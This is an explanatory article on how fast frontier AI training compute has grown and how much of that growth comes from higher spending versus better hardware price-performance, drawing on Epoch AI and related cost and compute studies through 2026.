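# Frontier AI training compute: how much of its growth is spending and how much is better hardware

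## Training compute, its cost, and what an improvement rate is

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a machine learning model. Such a model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. A language model, for instance, takes in a passage and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). The computer compares the prediction with the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The whole process is called a training run, and for the largest models it now uses thousands of specialised chips for two to four months.

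Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step, such as a multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores as digits plus an exponent, much like scientific notation. The European Union's AI Act uses the same unit, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives its legal definition as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed, the number of operations a chip does each second.

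A training run's total compute is roughly the FLOP used per token multiplied by the number of tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that making one prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter and working out the corrections takes about four more, so each token takes about six FLOP per parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, that is 2.4 trillion FLOP per token and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the whole run. A more detailed count of the same run gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

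These figures normally cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute on experiments and failed runs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as its final run.

Developers pay for so much training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been better. Erben and colleagues point to 231 language models, among which those trained with more compute predicted the next token better. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Stronger evidence comes from scaling laws, which describe how performance rises predictably with compute when researchers train one family of models at several sizes.

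The link is looser for any single skill, and it has weakened. Developers now get some gains from further training after the main phase and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, this further training took about a fifth of the compute budget, by one estimate that Erben and colleagues cite. Better algorithms also change what a developer gets from each FLOP, but they don't change the number of FLOP, so they appear in neither of the equations below.

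Compute is still the input that outsiders can count most easily. OpenAI argued in 2018 that progress in algorithms and data is hard to track, and that the compute used to train a single model is the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are.

### Two equations for training compute

The first equation describes the machinery:

Training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × running time × utilisation

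Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a large database of AI models, whose *Estimation* guide gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Erben and colleagues give 20–60%.

The guide's example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s each. At 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds per day, its training compute was 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

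The count from parameters and tokens is a check on this method. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, OpenAI got about 500 × 10¹⁵ FLOP from the hardware and 470 × 10¹⁵ from the operations. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The uncertainty is far larger when developers publish little. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 rests on secondhand reports, and the guide puts the uncertainty of such estimates at a factor of about 31 in either direction.

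The second equation describes the money:

Training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Training compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar by definition. The equation is informative only once we decide which dollars to count. Acquisition cost is the full purchase price of the hardware. Amortised cost is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, usually with energy added. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve, so that after one year it is worth about 72% of its purchase price. On that assumption, a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of a new chip's value. They estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy and that the amortised cost of the run, including energy, was $40 million.

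The choice also determines what "FLOP per dollar" means. Let N be the number of chips, H the speed of each, U utilisation, L the running time in years, P the price of a chip with its share of servers and networking, and d the fraction of its value that a chip loses per year (0.32 in the model of Cottier and colleagues). Leaving out energy, which is a small part of the total, and taking the chips as new:

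- Compute = N × H × U × L × seconds in a year
- Amortised cost ≈ N × P × L × d
- FLOP per amortised dollar ≈ (H ÷ P) × U × seconds in a year ÷ d

The number of chips and the running time cancel, leaving H ÷ P, the speed that a dollar of hardware buys. This is called price-performance. If utilisation and depreciation hold steady, FLOP per amortised dollar grows at the same rate as price-performance.

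With acquisition cost, N × P, running time does not cancel out of FLOP per dollar. A developer who uses the same chips for a run twice as long gets twice the FLOP per dollar of purchase price, even though the hardware has not improved. Amortised cost doubles with the running time, so FLOP per amortised dollar does not change. Amortised cost is therefore the safer choice for isolating hardware improvement.

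Measured price-performance also depends on the length of the numbers a chip works with. Moving from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format typically doubles the FLOP/s. Epoch AI's database counts all FLOPs equally, whatever their format, so a change of format alone can raise measured price-performance. Cottier and colleagues measure hardware progress at 32-bit precision and note that accounting for the shift to shorter formats would make their rate faster.

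In a hypothetical example of the second equation, a developer spends $10 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar and gets 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, it spends $30 million on a run using newer chips that deliver 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, and gets 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute has risen 4.2-fold, although the hardware improved only 1.4-fold. In the first equation, this could correspond to going from 3,000 chips to 9,000, each 1.4 times as fast for the same price, with running time and utilisation unchanged.

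Subtraction can't cleanly divide that increase of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between spending and hardware. Better chips on the old budget would have added 0.4 × 10²⁵, and the bigger budget with the old chips would have added 2 × 10²⁵. The remaining 0.8 × 10²⁵ arose only because both changed at once, so it can't be assigned to either. Growth factors leave no remainder, because multiplying the 3-fold growth in spending by the 1.4-fold improvement in hardware gives exactly the 4.2-fold growth in compute. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so each factor's contribution can be expressed as a share of the total.

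### Figures of merit

Price-performance is an example of what people who study technological change call a figure of merit, a measure of how well a technology does its job per unit of some limited resource, such as money, energy, mass or time. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (Woo and Magee, 2017) describes performance as output divided by price or by another constraint such as volume. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses the term "intensive" metric. In physics, an intensive property does not depend on the amount of material, so two cups of water at 40 degrees are still at 40 degrees when poured into one jug. A technology's improvement rate is the yearly rate at which its figure of merit rises or its unit cost falls.

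Suppose a 400-watt solar panel sells for $200 one year and $180 the next. The cost per watt falls 10%, from 50 cents to 45, and the watts per dollar rise 11%. An improvement rate measures this kind of change. It doesn't measure growth in the total wattage on a country's roofs. That total might double in the same year because households bought as many panels as in all previous years combined, and it would have doubled even if the price had stayed at $200. Buying more panels at the same price adds watts without changing the watts per dollar.

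The two kinds of quantity also tend to follow different paths. Woo and Magee compared them for 18 products in the United States, including the car. After cars came on the market in 1898, it took about 17 years for a tenth of households to own one, roughly six more to reach 30%, and five more to reach half. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first and slow again as the market fills up. Performance per unit of constraint rises roughly exponentially, and Woo and Magee found that it did not slow in the later stages, when adoption did.

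The two are connected, since the products with faster-improving technology also spread faster, but one cannot stand in for the other. (All 18 products eventually reached more than half of their market, so the sample leaves out technologies that improved and never caught on.)

### Converting between rates

Studies of compute and studies of technology report growth in different units, and the differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. Singh and colleagues write the performance Q of a technology at time t as

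Q(t) = Q₀ × exp(k × (t − t₀))

where Q₀ is the performance at the starting time t₀ and k is the continuous, or logarithmic, improvement rate. If g is the growth factor, the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year, then:

- continuous rate: k = ln g
- percentage per year: (g − 1) × 100
- doubling time in years: ln 2 ÷ ln g, or about 0.693 ÷ k
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year: log₁₀ g

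The invented example, with a fivefold rate added for comparison, comes out as follows.

| Quantity | Growth factor | Percentage per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.4 | 40% | 24.7 months | 0.146 | 0.336 |
| Budget | 3 | 200% | 7.6 months | 0.477 | 1.099 |
| Training compute | 4.2 | 320% | 5.8 months | 0.623 | 1.435 |
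| Fivefold growth | 5 | 400% | 5.2 months | 0.699 | 1.609 |

In the last two columns, the figures for FLOP per dollar and budget add up to the figure for compute. The percentages do not add up this way, since increases of 40% and 200% combine to give an increase of 320%. Continuous rates also have the same size for a rise and the equivalent fall. A 1.4-fold rise in FLOP per dollar is the same change as a 29% fall in dollars per FLOP. The fall looks smaller as a percentage, but the continuous rates are 0.336 and −0.336.

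All of these units are in current use. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) gives doubling times, such as 20 months for training compute before 2010, which is growth of about 1.5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard gives the recent growth in training compute for frontier language models as 5× a year, a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* reports annual improvement of 19–37% for information technology and 3–13% for energy technology.

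The choice between an ordinary percentage and a continuous rate hardly matters at a few per cent a year, since 7% growth is a continuous rate of 6.8%, but it matters a great deal at the speeds common in AI. Singh and colleagues used patent citations to estimate improvement rates for 1,757 areas of technology, and their fastest is 228.8% a year. Read as an ordinary percentage, that is a growth factor of 3.3. Read as the exponent k in their equation, which seems the right reading, it is a factor of 9.9. Fivefold growth in training compute is 400% as an ordinary percentage and 161% as a continuous rate. If 228.8% is a continuous rate, training compute grows more slowly than the fastest technology improves, though comparing 228.8% with 400% would suggest that it outpaces every technology on the list.

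Even in the same units, the two numbers may not measure the same kind of thing. How much of the four- to fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute comes from developers spending more on each run, and how much from hardware that does more computation per dollar? Which part of that growth can fairly be compared with the per-dollar and per-unit rates in datasets that cover many technologies?

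## How fast frontier training compute has grown

Researchers have to estimate how fast training compute has grown because developers rarely publish the FLOP count of a training run. They estimate the compute used to train each model, plot the estimates against release dates and fit a line. The growth rate therefore depends on the quality of the estimates and on which models the researchers include.

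### Estimating a single training run

When developers describe a model in enough detail, researchers can count its operations. OpenAI did this for AlexNet, starting from the roughly 0.75 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) that the network needs to process one image. Each multiply-add is two FLOP. Including the arithmetic for the corrections triples the count. AlexNet's developers ran through 1.2 million images 90 times, so:

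1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 passes × 0.75 × 10⁹ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI's figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, presumably from less rounded inputs. OpenAI uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the computation a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet's training compute was 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

Without those details, researchers use chip-hours. AlexNet's developers wrote that training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI took 5.5 days and assumed that the cards achieved a third of their peak:

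2 cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, about 7% above the count from operations. The close agreement is partly luck, since the difference between five days and six is 20%, and the 33% came from OpenAI's general experience with graphics cards. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. The two methods agree less well in the other cases where OpenAI used both. For a Google project that automated the search for good network designs, counting operations gives 22 petaflop/s-days and using chip-hours gives 31. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

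Compute estimates can also depend on how FLOPs are counted. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts a multiply-add as two FLOPs, to match the way chip makers advertise peak speed, while some software counts it as one, which halves the total.

The chip-hours method can produce large errors when a developer's description is ambiguous. Three estimates for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, span a factor of 40. The highest, 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assumed 600 agents (separate copies of the player) training for 14 days on 16 chips each. Alex Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) assumed 12 agents, 44 days and 32 chips each, and got 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. A commenter pointed out that Lyzhov had confused chips with the boards that hold several of them, and cut his figure to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

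### Estimates of the growth rate, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered 15 systems. Between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that taught itself the game of Go in 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold. OpenAI described this as roughly tenfold a year and later put the doubling time at 3.4 months, which is 11.5× a year. (Before 2012 the doubling time was about two years, close to Moore's law.)

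OpenAI had picked well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. It separately listed some recent work that had used little, including the 0.089 petaflop/s-day training run in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. So the tenfold rate describes growth in the experiments that used the most compute, and important research didn't always need that much.

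Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. He found that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Both analyses depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a run so large for its date that it makes growth look steep up to 2017 and flat afterwards.

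Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute. They found a doubling time of 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, or about 4.4× growth a year. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the line to 1,000 random resamplings of the data, multiplying each compute estimate by a random number between a half and two. In 95% of the refits, the doubling time was between 5.0 and 6.2 months.

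When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period OpenAI studied, the doubling time fell to 3.7 months, so the two studies disagree mostly because they cover different years. Sevilla and colleagues also looked separately at models that had used far more compute than their contemporaries since late 2015. Training compute for these models grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months. The researchers chose the models by eye, then set a statistical cut-off to match, and said they weren't confident in the distinction.

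In 2024 Epoch AI measured the growth in training compute again, using 333 notable models where the earlier work had used 98 for the same era. A notable model is one with a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognised test, historical importance or many users. Training compute for these models had grown 4.1× a year since 2010. For frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, it had grown 5.3× a year.

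### How the rate depends on the choice of models

Epoch AI also varied the definition of the frontier and the shape of the line, with these results.

| Models counted by Epoch AI | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Frontier models, single trend | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Frontier models, trend changes slope, without AlphaGo | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
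| The same, with a jump allowed at the break | from about 2018 | 4.8× | 3.8–6.0× |
| Frontier models, trend changes slope, with AlphaGo | from about 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models, trend changes slope | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The intervals are 90% ranges, although Epoch AI labels the last one 90% in one place and 80% in another. They account for uncertainty from which models happened to be in the sample, but not for errors that shift many estimates in the same direction.

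AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, both from 2017, used so much compute for their time that including them raises the start of the recent trend line and makes its slope gentler. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went to simulating games to generate training data, which is not typical of modern models. That seems reasonable, but it raises the estimated recent growth rate from 3.3× to 4.2× per year. Over six years, that is the difference between 1,300-fold and 5,500-fold growth.

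Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's training compute differ by a factor of more than 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, whereas a later table from Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10²⁰. The two figures probably cover different work, and the lower one may leave out the simulated games. OpenAI's fast rate doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero, though. In Epoch AI's table, compute rises 14,000-fold, or about 11× a year, in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT, Google's 2016 translation system.

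Epoch AI tried different break dates and kept the one that fit best, January 2018, with an uncertainty range of October 2016 to August 2019. The slowdown is better established than its date, because a line with a break fit better than a single straight line in every resampling, whether or not the data included AlphaGo. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that developers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small for the hardware available, and that growth slowed once they needed large dedicated clusters.

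Training compute has grown between 5.15× and 5.44× a year since 2010 for any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 models. Selecting models by a statistical threshold instead of a fixed number changes the rate much more. Under the older definition of a large-scale model from Sevilla and colleagues, the same data give 3.7× a year.

The 9.5× growth for language models mostly reflects catching up. Language models started well below the largest systems in other fields and reached the overall frontier around 2020. Growth among the largest language models then slowed to about 5×.

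As a check, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× a year would put the largest model at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 5× a year would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 is estimated at 2 × 10²⁵. The test is limited because Epoch AI chose the rates after seeing the outcome. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have considered rates from 3× to 7×. Epoch AI recommended 4–5× a year as a summary. For frontier models of all kinds since 2018, the lower end of that range has better support.

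### From 2024 to November 2026

Epoch AI's trends dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, shows that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020. That figure counts the top five language models instead of the top ten. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

The same dashboard gives the total increase since 2020 as about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, growth from the start of 2020 would reach that level after 5.7 years, in autumn 2025. By November 2026, it would exceed 50,000-fold. This suggests that the trend includes little or no data from 2026, although the 10,000-fold figure is rounded.

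The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is around 1,600 times the compute used for GPT-3 a little over five years earlier, or growth of 4.2× a year. If the Grok 4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the growth rate would be between 3.4× and 5.3× a year.

The models trained with the most compute are no longer reliably the best. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from that February, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, the main phase of training on large amounts of data, according to *Where have the really big AI models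 gone?* from the AI news outlet Transformer.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining by doing more post-training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and data to apply these methods at GPT-4.5's scale. The explanation is an outside inference, and the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data.

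Epoch AI also noted that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If "frontier" means the best-performing models, training compute therefore grew by less than 1.6× a year. The 5× rate is for the largest runs, some of which, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals. Neither rate includes the compute used for experiments while developing a model. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute than GPT-4.5 once those experiments are counted.

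### How much of the trend rests on disclosure

Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rates nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Inflection-2 is the only model whose developer published the total directly. Six other high-precision figures come from parameter counts and dataset sizes. The remaining two, for Grok-2 and Grok-3, are based on training time, available hardware, and published material and statements from xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. For eight of the speculative models, Epoch AI gives no number and judges only that they passed the threshold.

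For seven of the low-precision models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores (results on standard tests). It fitted curves relating compute to scores for models with known compute, then used the curves to estimate each closed model's compute from its scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10²⁴.

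The benchmark method estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Epoch AI's table of notable models lists 2.1 × 10²⁶. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's training compute grew 1.8× a year by the lower figure and 3.2× a year by the higher one.

The benchmark method also works less well for newer models. Better algorithms raise scores without extra training compute, so the method overestimates the compute used to train recent models. Reasoning models raise their scores further by using more compute when they answer, and Epoch AI doesn't use the method for them. Most leading closed models since late 2024 are reasoning models.

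Epoch AI's lists of individual estimates contain no model from 2026, and its table of notable models ends in September 2025. Epoch AI projected from earlier data that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The table has three models above that threshold: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but neither list has an estimate for it, so the prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 remains untested.

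## The growth in spending on training runs

Developers disclose the cost of a training run even less often than the compute it used, so researchers have to estimate costs too. In the most detailed attempt, Cottier and colleagues estimated the training costs of 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and December 2023. They based their estimates on 142 purchase and rental prices for 24 kinds of chip.

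### The cost model, step by step

The calculation starts with the price of one chip. For graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip Nvidia sells, the researchers used the earliest price they could find. A chip also needs a server, with ordinary processors, memory and links to the other chips. Nvidia's eight-chip servers cost between 1.54 and 1.69 times as much as eight separate chips. The network that joins the servers accounts for about 19% of the cost of the whole cluster, so the researchers multiplied the server cost by 1.23 to include it.

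Google doesn't sell its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs Google in two ways. For the 2021 version, scaling the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia chip gave about $2,200, and scaling the price of an Nvidia chip gave about $12,100. They took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), roughly $5,200.

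The next step reduces the chip's value for its age:

Start value = purchase price ÷ exp(0.322 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.322 comes from a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, converted to a continuous rate (0.14 × ln 10). The cost of the run is the value that the chips lose while they work on it:

Amortised cost ≈ start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.322

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Cottier and colleagues used chip-hours because they could often calculate them from the training compute and the speed the chips achieved, even when a developer had disclosed neither the number of chips nor the length of the run. The formula approximates depreciation as a straight line. Over a full year it reduces a chip's value by 32%, compared with 28% on the exact curve, but the difference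 is tiny for runs of a few months.

The last component is the cost of energy, which is the server's rated power multiplied by the average fraction of that power it draws (75% for GPUs), an allowance for cooling and power distribution, the chip-hours, and the price of electricity.

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its developers published the number of chip-hours, which was 1,161,261 on Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020. Suppose training began 1.6 years after the chips became available, each chip's share of a server has a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts, and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

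- Chip, server and network: $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 ≈ $30,600 per chip
- Value at the start of training: $30,600 ÷ exp(0.322 × 1.6) ≈ $18,300 per chip
- Chip-years: 1,161,261 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 132.6
- Hardware cost: $18,300 × 132.6 × 0.322 ≈ $780,000
- Energy cost: 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.25 × 1,161,261 × $0.08 ≈ $70,000

The total is about $850,000. Cottier and colleagues give $0.8 million in one place and $900,000 in another.

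They also compared their estimates with what two developers reported spending. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the energy of a project with a €3 million grant, which suggests it cost about $1.2 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training logbook gives $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, but the researchers' estimate was only $700,000. Both estimates were too low, by about 65% for OPT-175B. If the estimates were always too low by the same proportion, the growth rate wouldn't be affected, but two runs from the same year can't show whether the proportion is constant. Their 90% range for the cost of a single GPU-trained model is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

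On average, 44% of the cost of a run went on chips, 29% on the rest of the server, 17% on the network and 9% on energy. The estimates leave out data-centre buildings, the purchase of training data and researchers' pay. For the four models where Cottier and colleagues estimated this, staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of development costs. Pay doesn't buy any FLOP directly, so a comparison of spending with training compute should exclude it.

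### Growth from 2016 to 2023

Cottier and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of cost, as others had done for compute, and repeated the fit with different ways of counting cost.

| Way of counting cost | Growth per year | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware plus energy | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9× | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on TPUs | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7× | 22 |
| Cloud rental prices | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1× | 36 |
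| Purchase price of the hardware | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0× | 40 |

The cloud method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud provider's hourly price, so it doesn't involve a depreciation rate. Its cost estimates were about twice as high on average as the amortised ones. Cottier and colleagues expected this, because frontier developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals. The growth rate was almost the same, which is good evidence that the 2.4× figure doesn't depend on how the costs were amortised.

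Excluding the models trained on Google's TPUs makes more difference, raising the growth in costs from 2.4× to 3.0× a year (2.9× in the study's text). Over seven years, that gap compounds to nearly a factor of five. Some of it is real, since Google avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. In Epoch AI's table of cost estimates, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $30 million, about three times as much computation per dollar as GPT-4, which was released the same year and used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for $40 million. But the size of the saving depends on a rough estimate of $5,000 per TPU. The 2.4× rate is the better guide to the frontier as a whole, though it involves more guesswork, and 3.0× better describes developers who buy their chips.

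### Purchase price and amortised cost

For GPT-4, the amortised cost of $40 million was only 5% of the $800 million purchase price. A run of a few months uses up little of a chip's value, and chips that are already a year or two old have less value left to lose.

The $800 million purchase cost matters to a company deciding whether it can compete at the frontier, because the company or its cloud provider has to find that money before training starts. The $40 million amortised cost is closer to what GPT-4 itself cost, since the chips could go on to train and run other models. Amortised cost rose about 20-fold from GPT-3, which cost about $2 million, to GPT-4. Comparing GPT-3's amortised cost with GPT-4's purchase cost would wrongly suggest a 400-fold increase.

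Amortised cost should also grow faster than purchase cost, because training runs have been getting about 1.2× longer each year and a longer run uses up more of the same hardware. Since amortised cost grew 2.4× a year, purchase cost should have grown about 2× a year, but Cottier and colleagues measured 2.5×. They attribute the discrepancy to the two analyses covering slightly different models. If they are right, adding or removing a few models can change these growth rates by about a quarter, so the difference between 2.4× and 2.5× is not meaningful.

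### A depreciation rate taken from hardware progress

Cottier and colleagues assume that used AI chips lose value as fast as price-performance improves. Their rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year is therefore an earlier estimate of price-performance improvement, not a measurement of how fast used chips lose value. This looks circular, because hardware progress seems to be built into the cost estimates that researchers then use to separate spending from hardware progress.

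The assumed depreciation rate has little effect on cost estimates for GPU-trained models, because it appears twice in the formula and the two effects partly cancel. Faster depreciation leaves a chip with less value when training starts, but the run then uses up a larger share of that value. Cottier and colleagues tested rates of 0.10 and 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, the ends of the 90% range for the price-performance trend. Average costs fell by 15% at the lower rate and rose by 10% at the higher one. At 0.30, they rose by 30%. The growth rate of costs barely moved in these tests, because changing a fixed depreciation rate raises or lowers the costs of early and late models by similar proportions. The growth comes from chip prices and chip-hours.

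A fixed depreciation rate misses changes in the pace of hardware progress. Epoch AI now estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49× a year since 2023, while the formula's rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year implies 1.38×. If chips lose value correspondingly faster, the formula understates the cost of a run on new chips by about a fifth. Correcting this would shift the level of costs once, so it would add only a little to growth measured over several years.

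For the 19 models trained on TPUs, dividing compute by estimated cost is a partly circular way to measure hardware progress. Cottier and colleagues estimated a TPU's cost from the price of an Nvidia chip from another year and adjusted for the difference in dates using the same rate of 0.14, so the result partly reproduces the rate they assumed.

### Growth since 2023

Epoch AI's page on training costs still puts their growth at 2.4× a year, but its trends dashboard now gives 3.5×. The dashboard gives no method, sample or confidence interval for the higher figure.

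Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated the training cost of 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. It divided each system's training compute by the FLOP per dollar that the general trend in GPU prices implied for its release date. Costs grew by 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, or about 3.2×. Ben Cottier, who wrote the report, noted that this result follows from combining the trends in compute and GPU price-performance, and that subtracting the growth in price-performance from the growth in compute, both in orders of magnitude, gave a similar answer.

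With the dashboard's current figures, that subtraction gives 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53 orders of magnitude, or 3.4× a year. Using the older hardware rate of 0.14 gives 3.6×. The published 3.5× falls between them, which suggests but doesn't establish that Epoch AI calculated it this way. If it did, the figure is the compute trend converted into dollars, and using it to work out how much hardware contributed to compute growth would just return the hardware rate used in the subtraction.

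Individual cost estimates offer a rough check. These are in 2023 dollars, and Epoch AI rounds them heavily.

- From GNMT in September 2016 ($200,000) to Grok 4 in July 2025 ($500 million): 2.4× a year
- From OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in December 2019 ($4 million), to Grok 4: 2.4× a year
- From GPT-3 in May 2020 ($2 million) to Grok 4: 2.9× a year
- From GPT-4 in March 2023 ($40 million) to Grok 4: 3.0× a year

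None of these rates reaches 3.5× a year. Starting with GPT-3 gives a faster rate than starting with OpenAI Five because language models were still catching up with game-playing systems in both spending and compute. A trend for language models alone would therefore be steeper than one for the most expensive runs of any kind. The comparisons depend on single models, and all four end with Grok 4, so an error in its estimate would shift them all. The evidence so far supports growth of 2.4–3× a year better than 3.5×.

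The record cost of a training run also rises in jumps. It went from $4 million at the end of 2019 to only $5 million for GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and then to $40 million for GPT-4 less than four months later. Short-run trends can therefore overstate or understate long-run growth. Epoch AI's 2023 report found that costs for large-scale systems grew by just 0.2 orders of magnitude (1.6×) a year, based on 25 systems. Extending that trend implied a cost of about $80 million for a large-scale run at the start of 2030. Grok 4 passed that level more than four years early, even allowing for differences in how the two estimates count cost.

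No run since Grok 4 appears to have a higher published cost estimate. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, which was still about ten times GPT-4's at the latest observation, in July 2026. The chart covers only models with cost estimates, so it can't show whether developers have stopped setting spending records or stopped releasing the information.

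### Company budgets and final training runs

The best evidence for 2026 comes from company accounts, which cover more than training runs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports, in a finding dated 18 November 2026, that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

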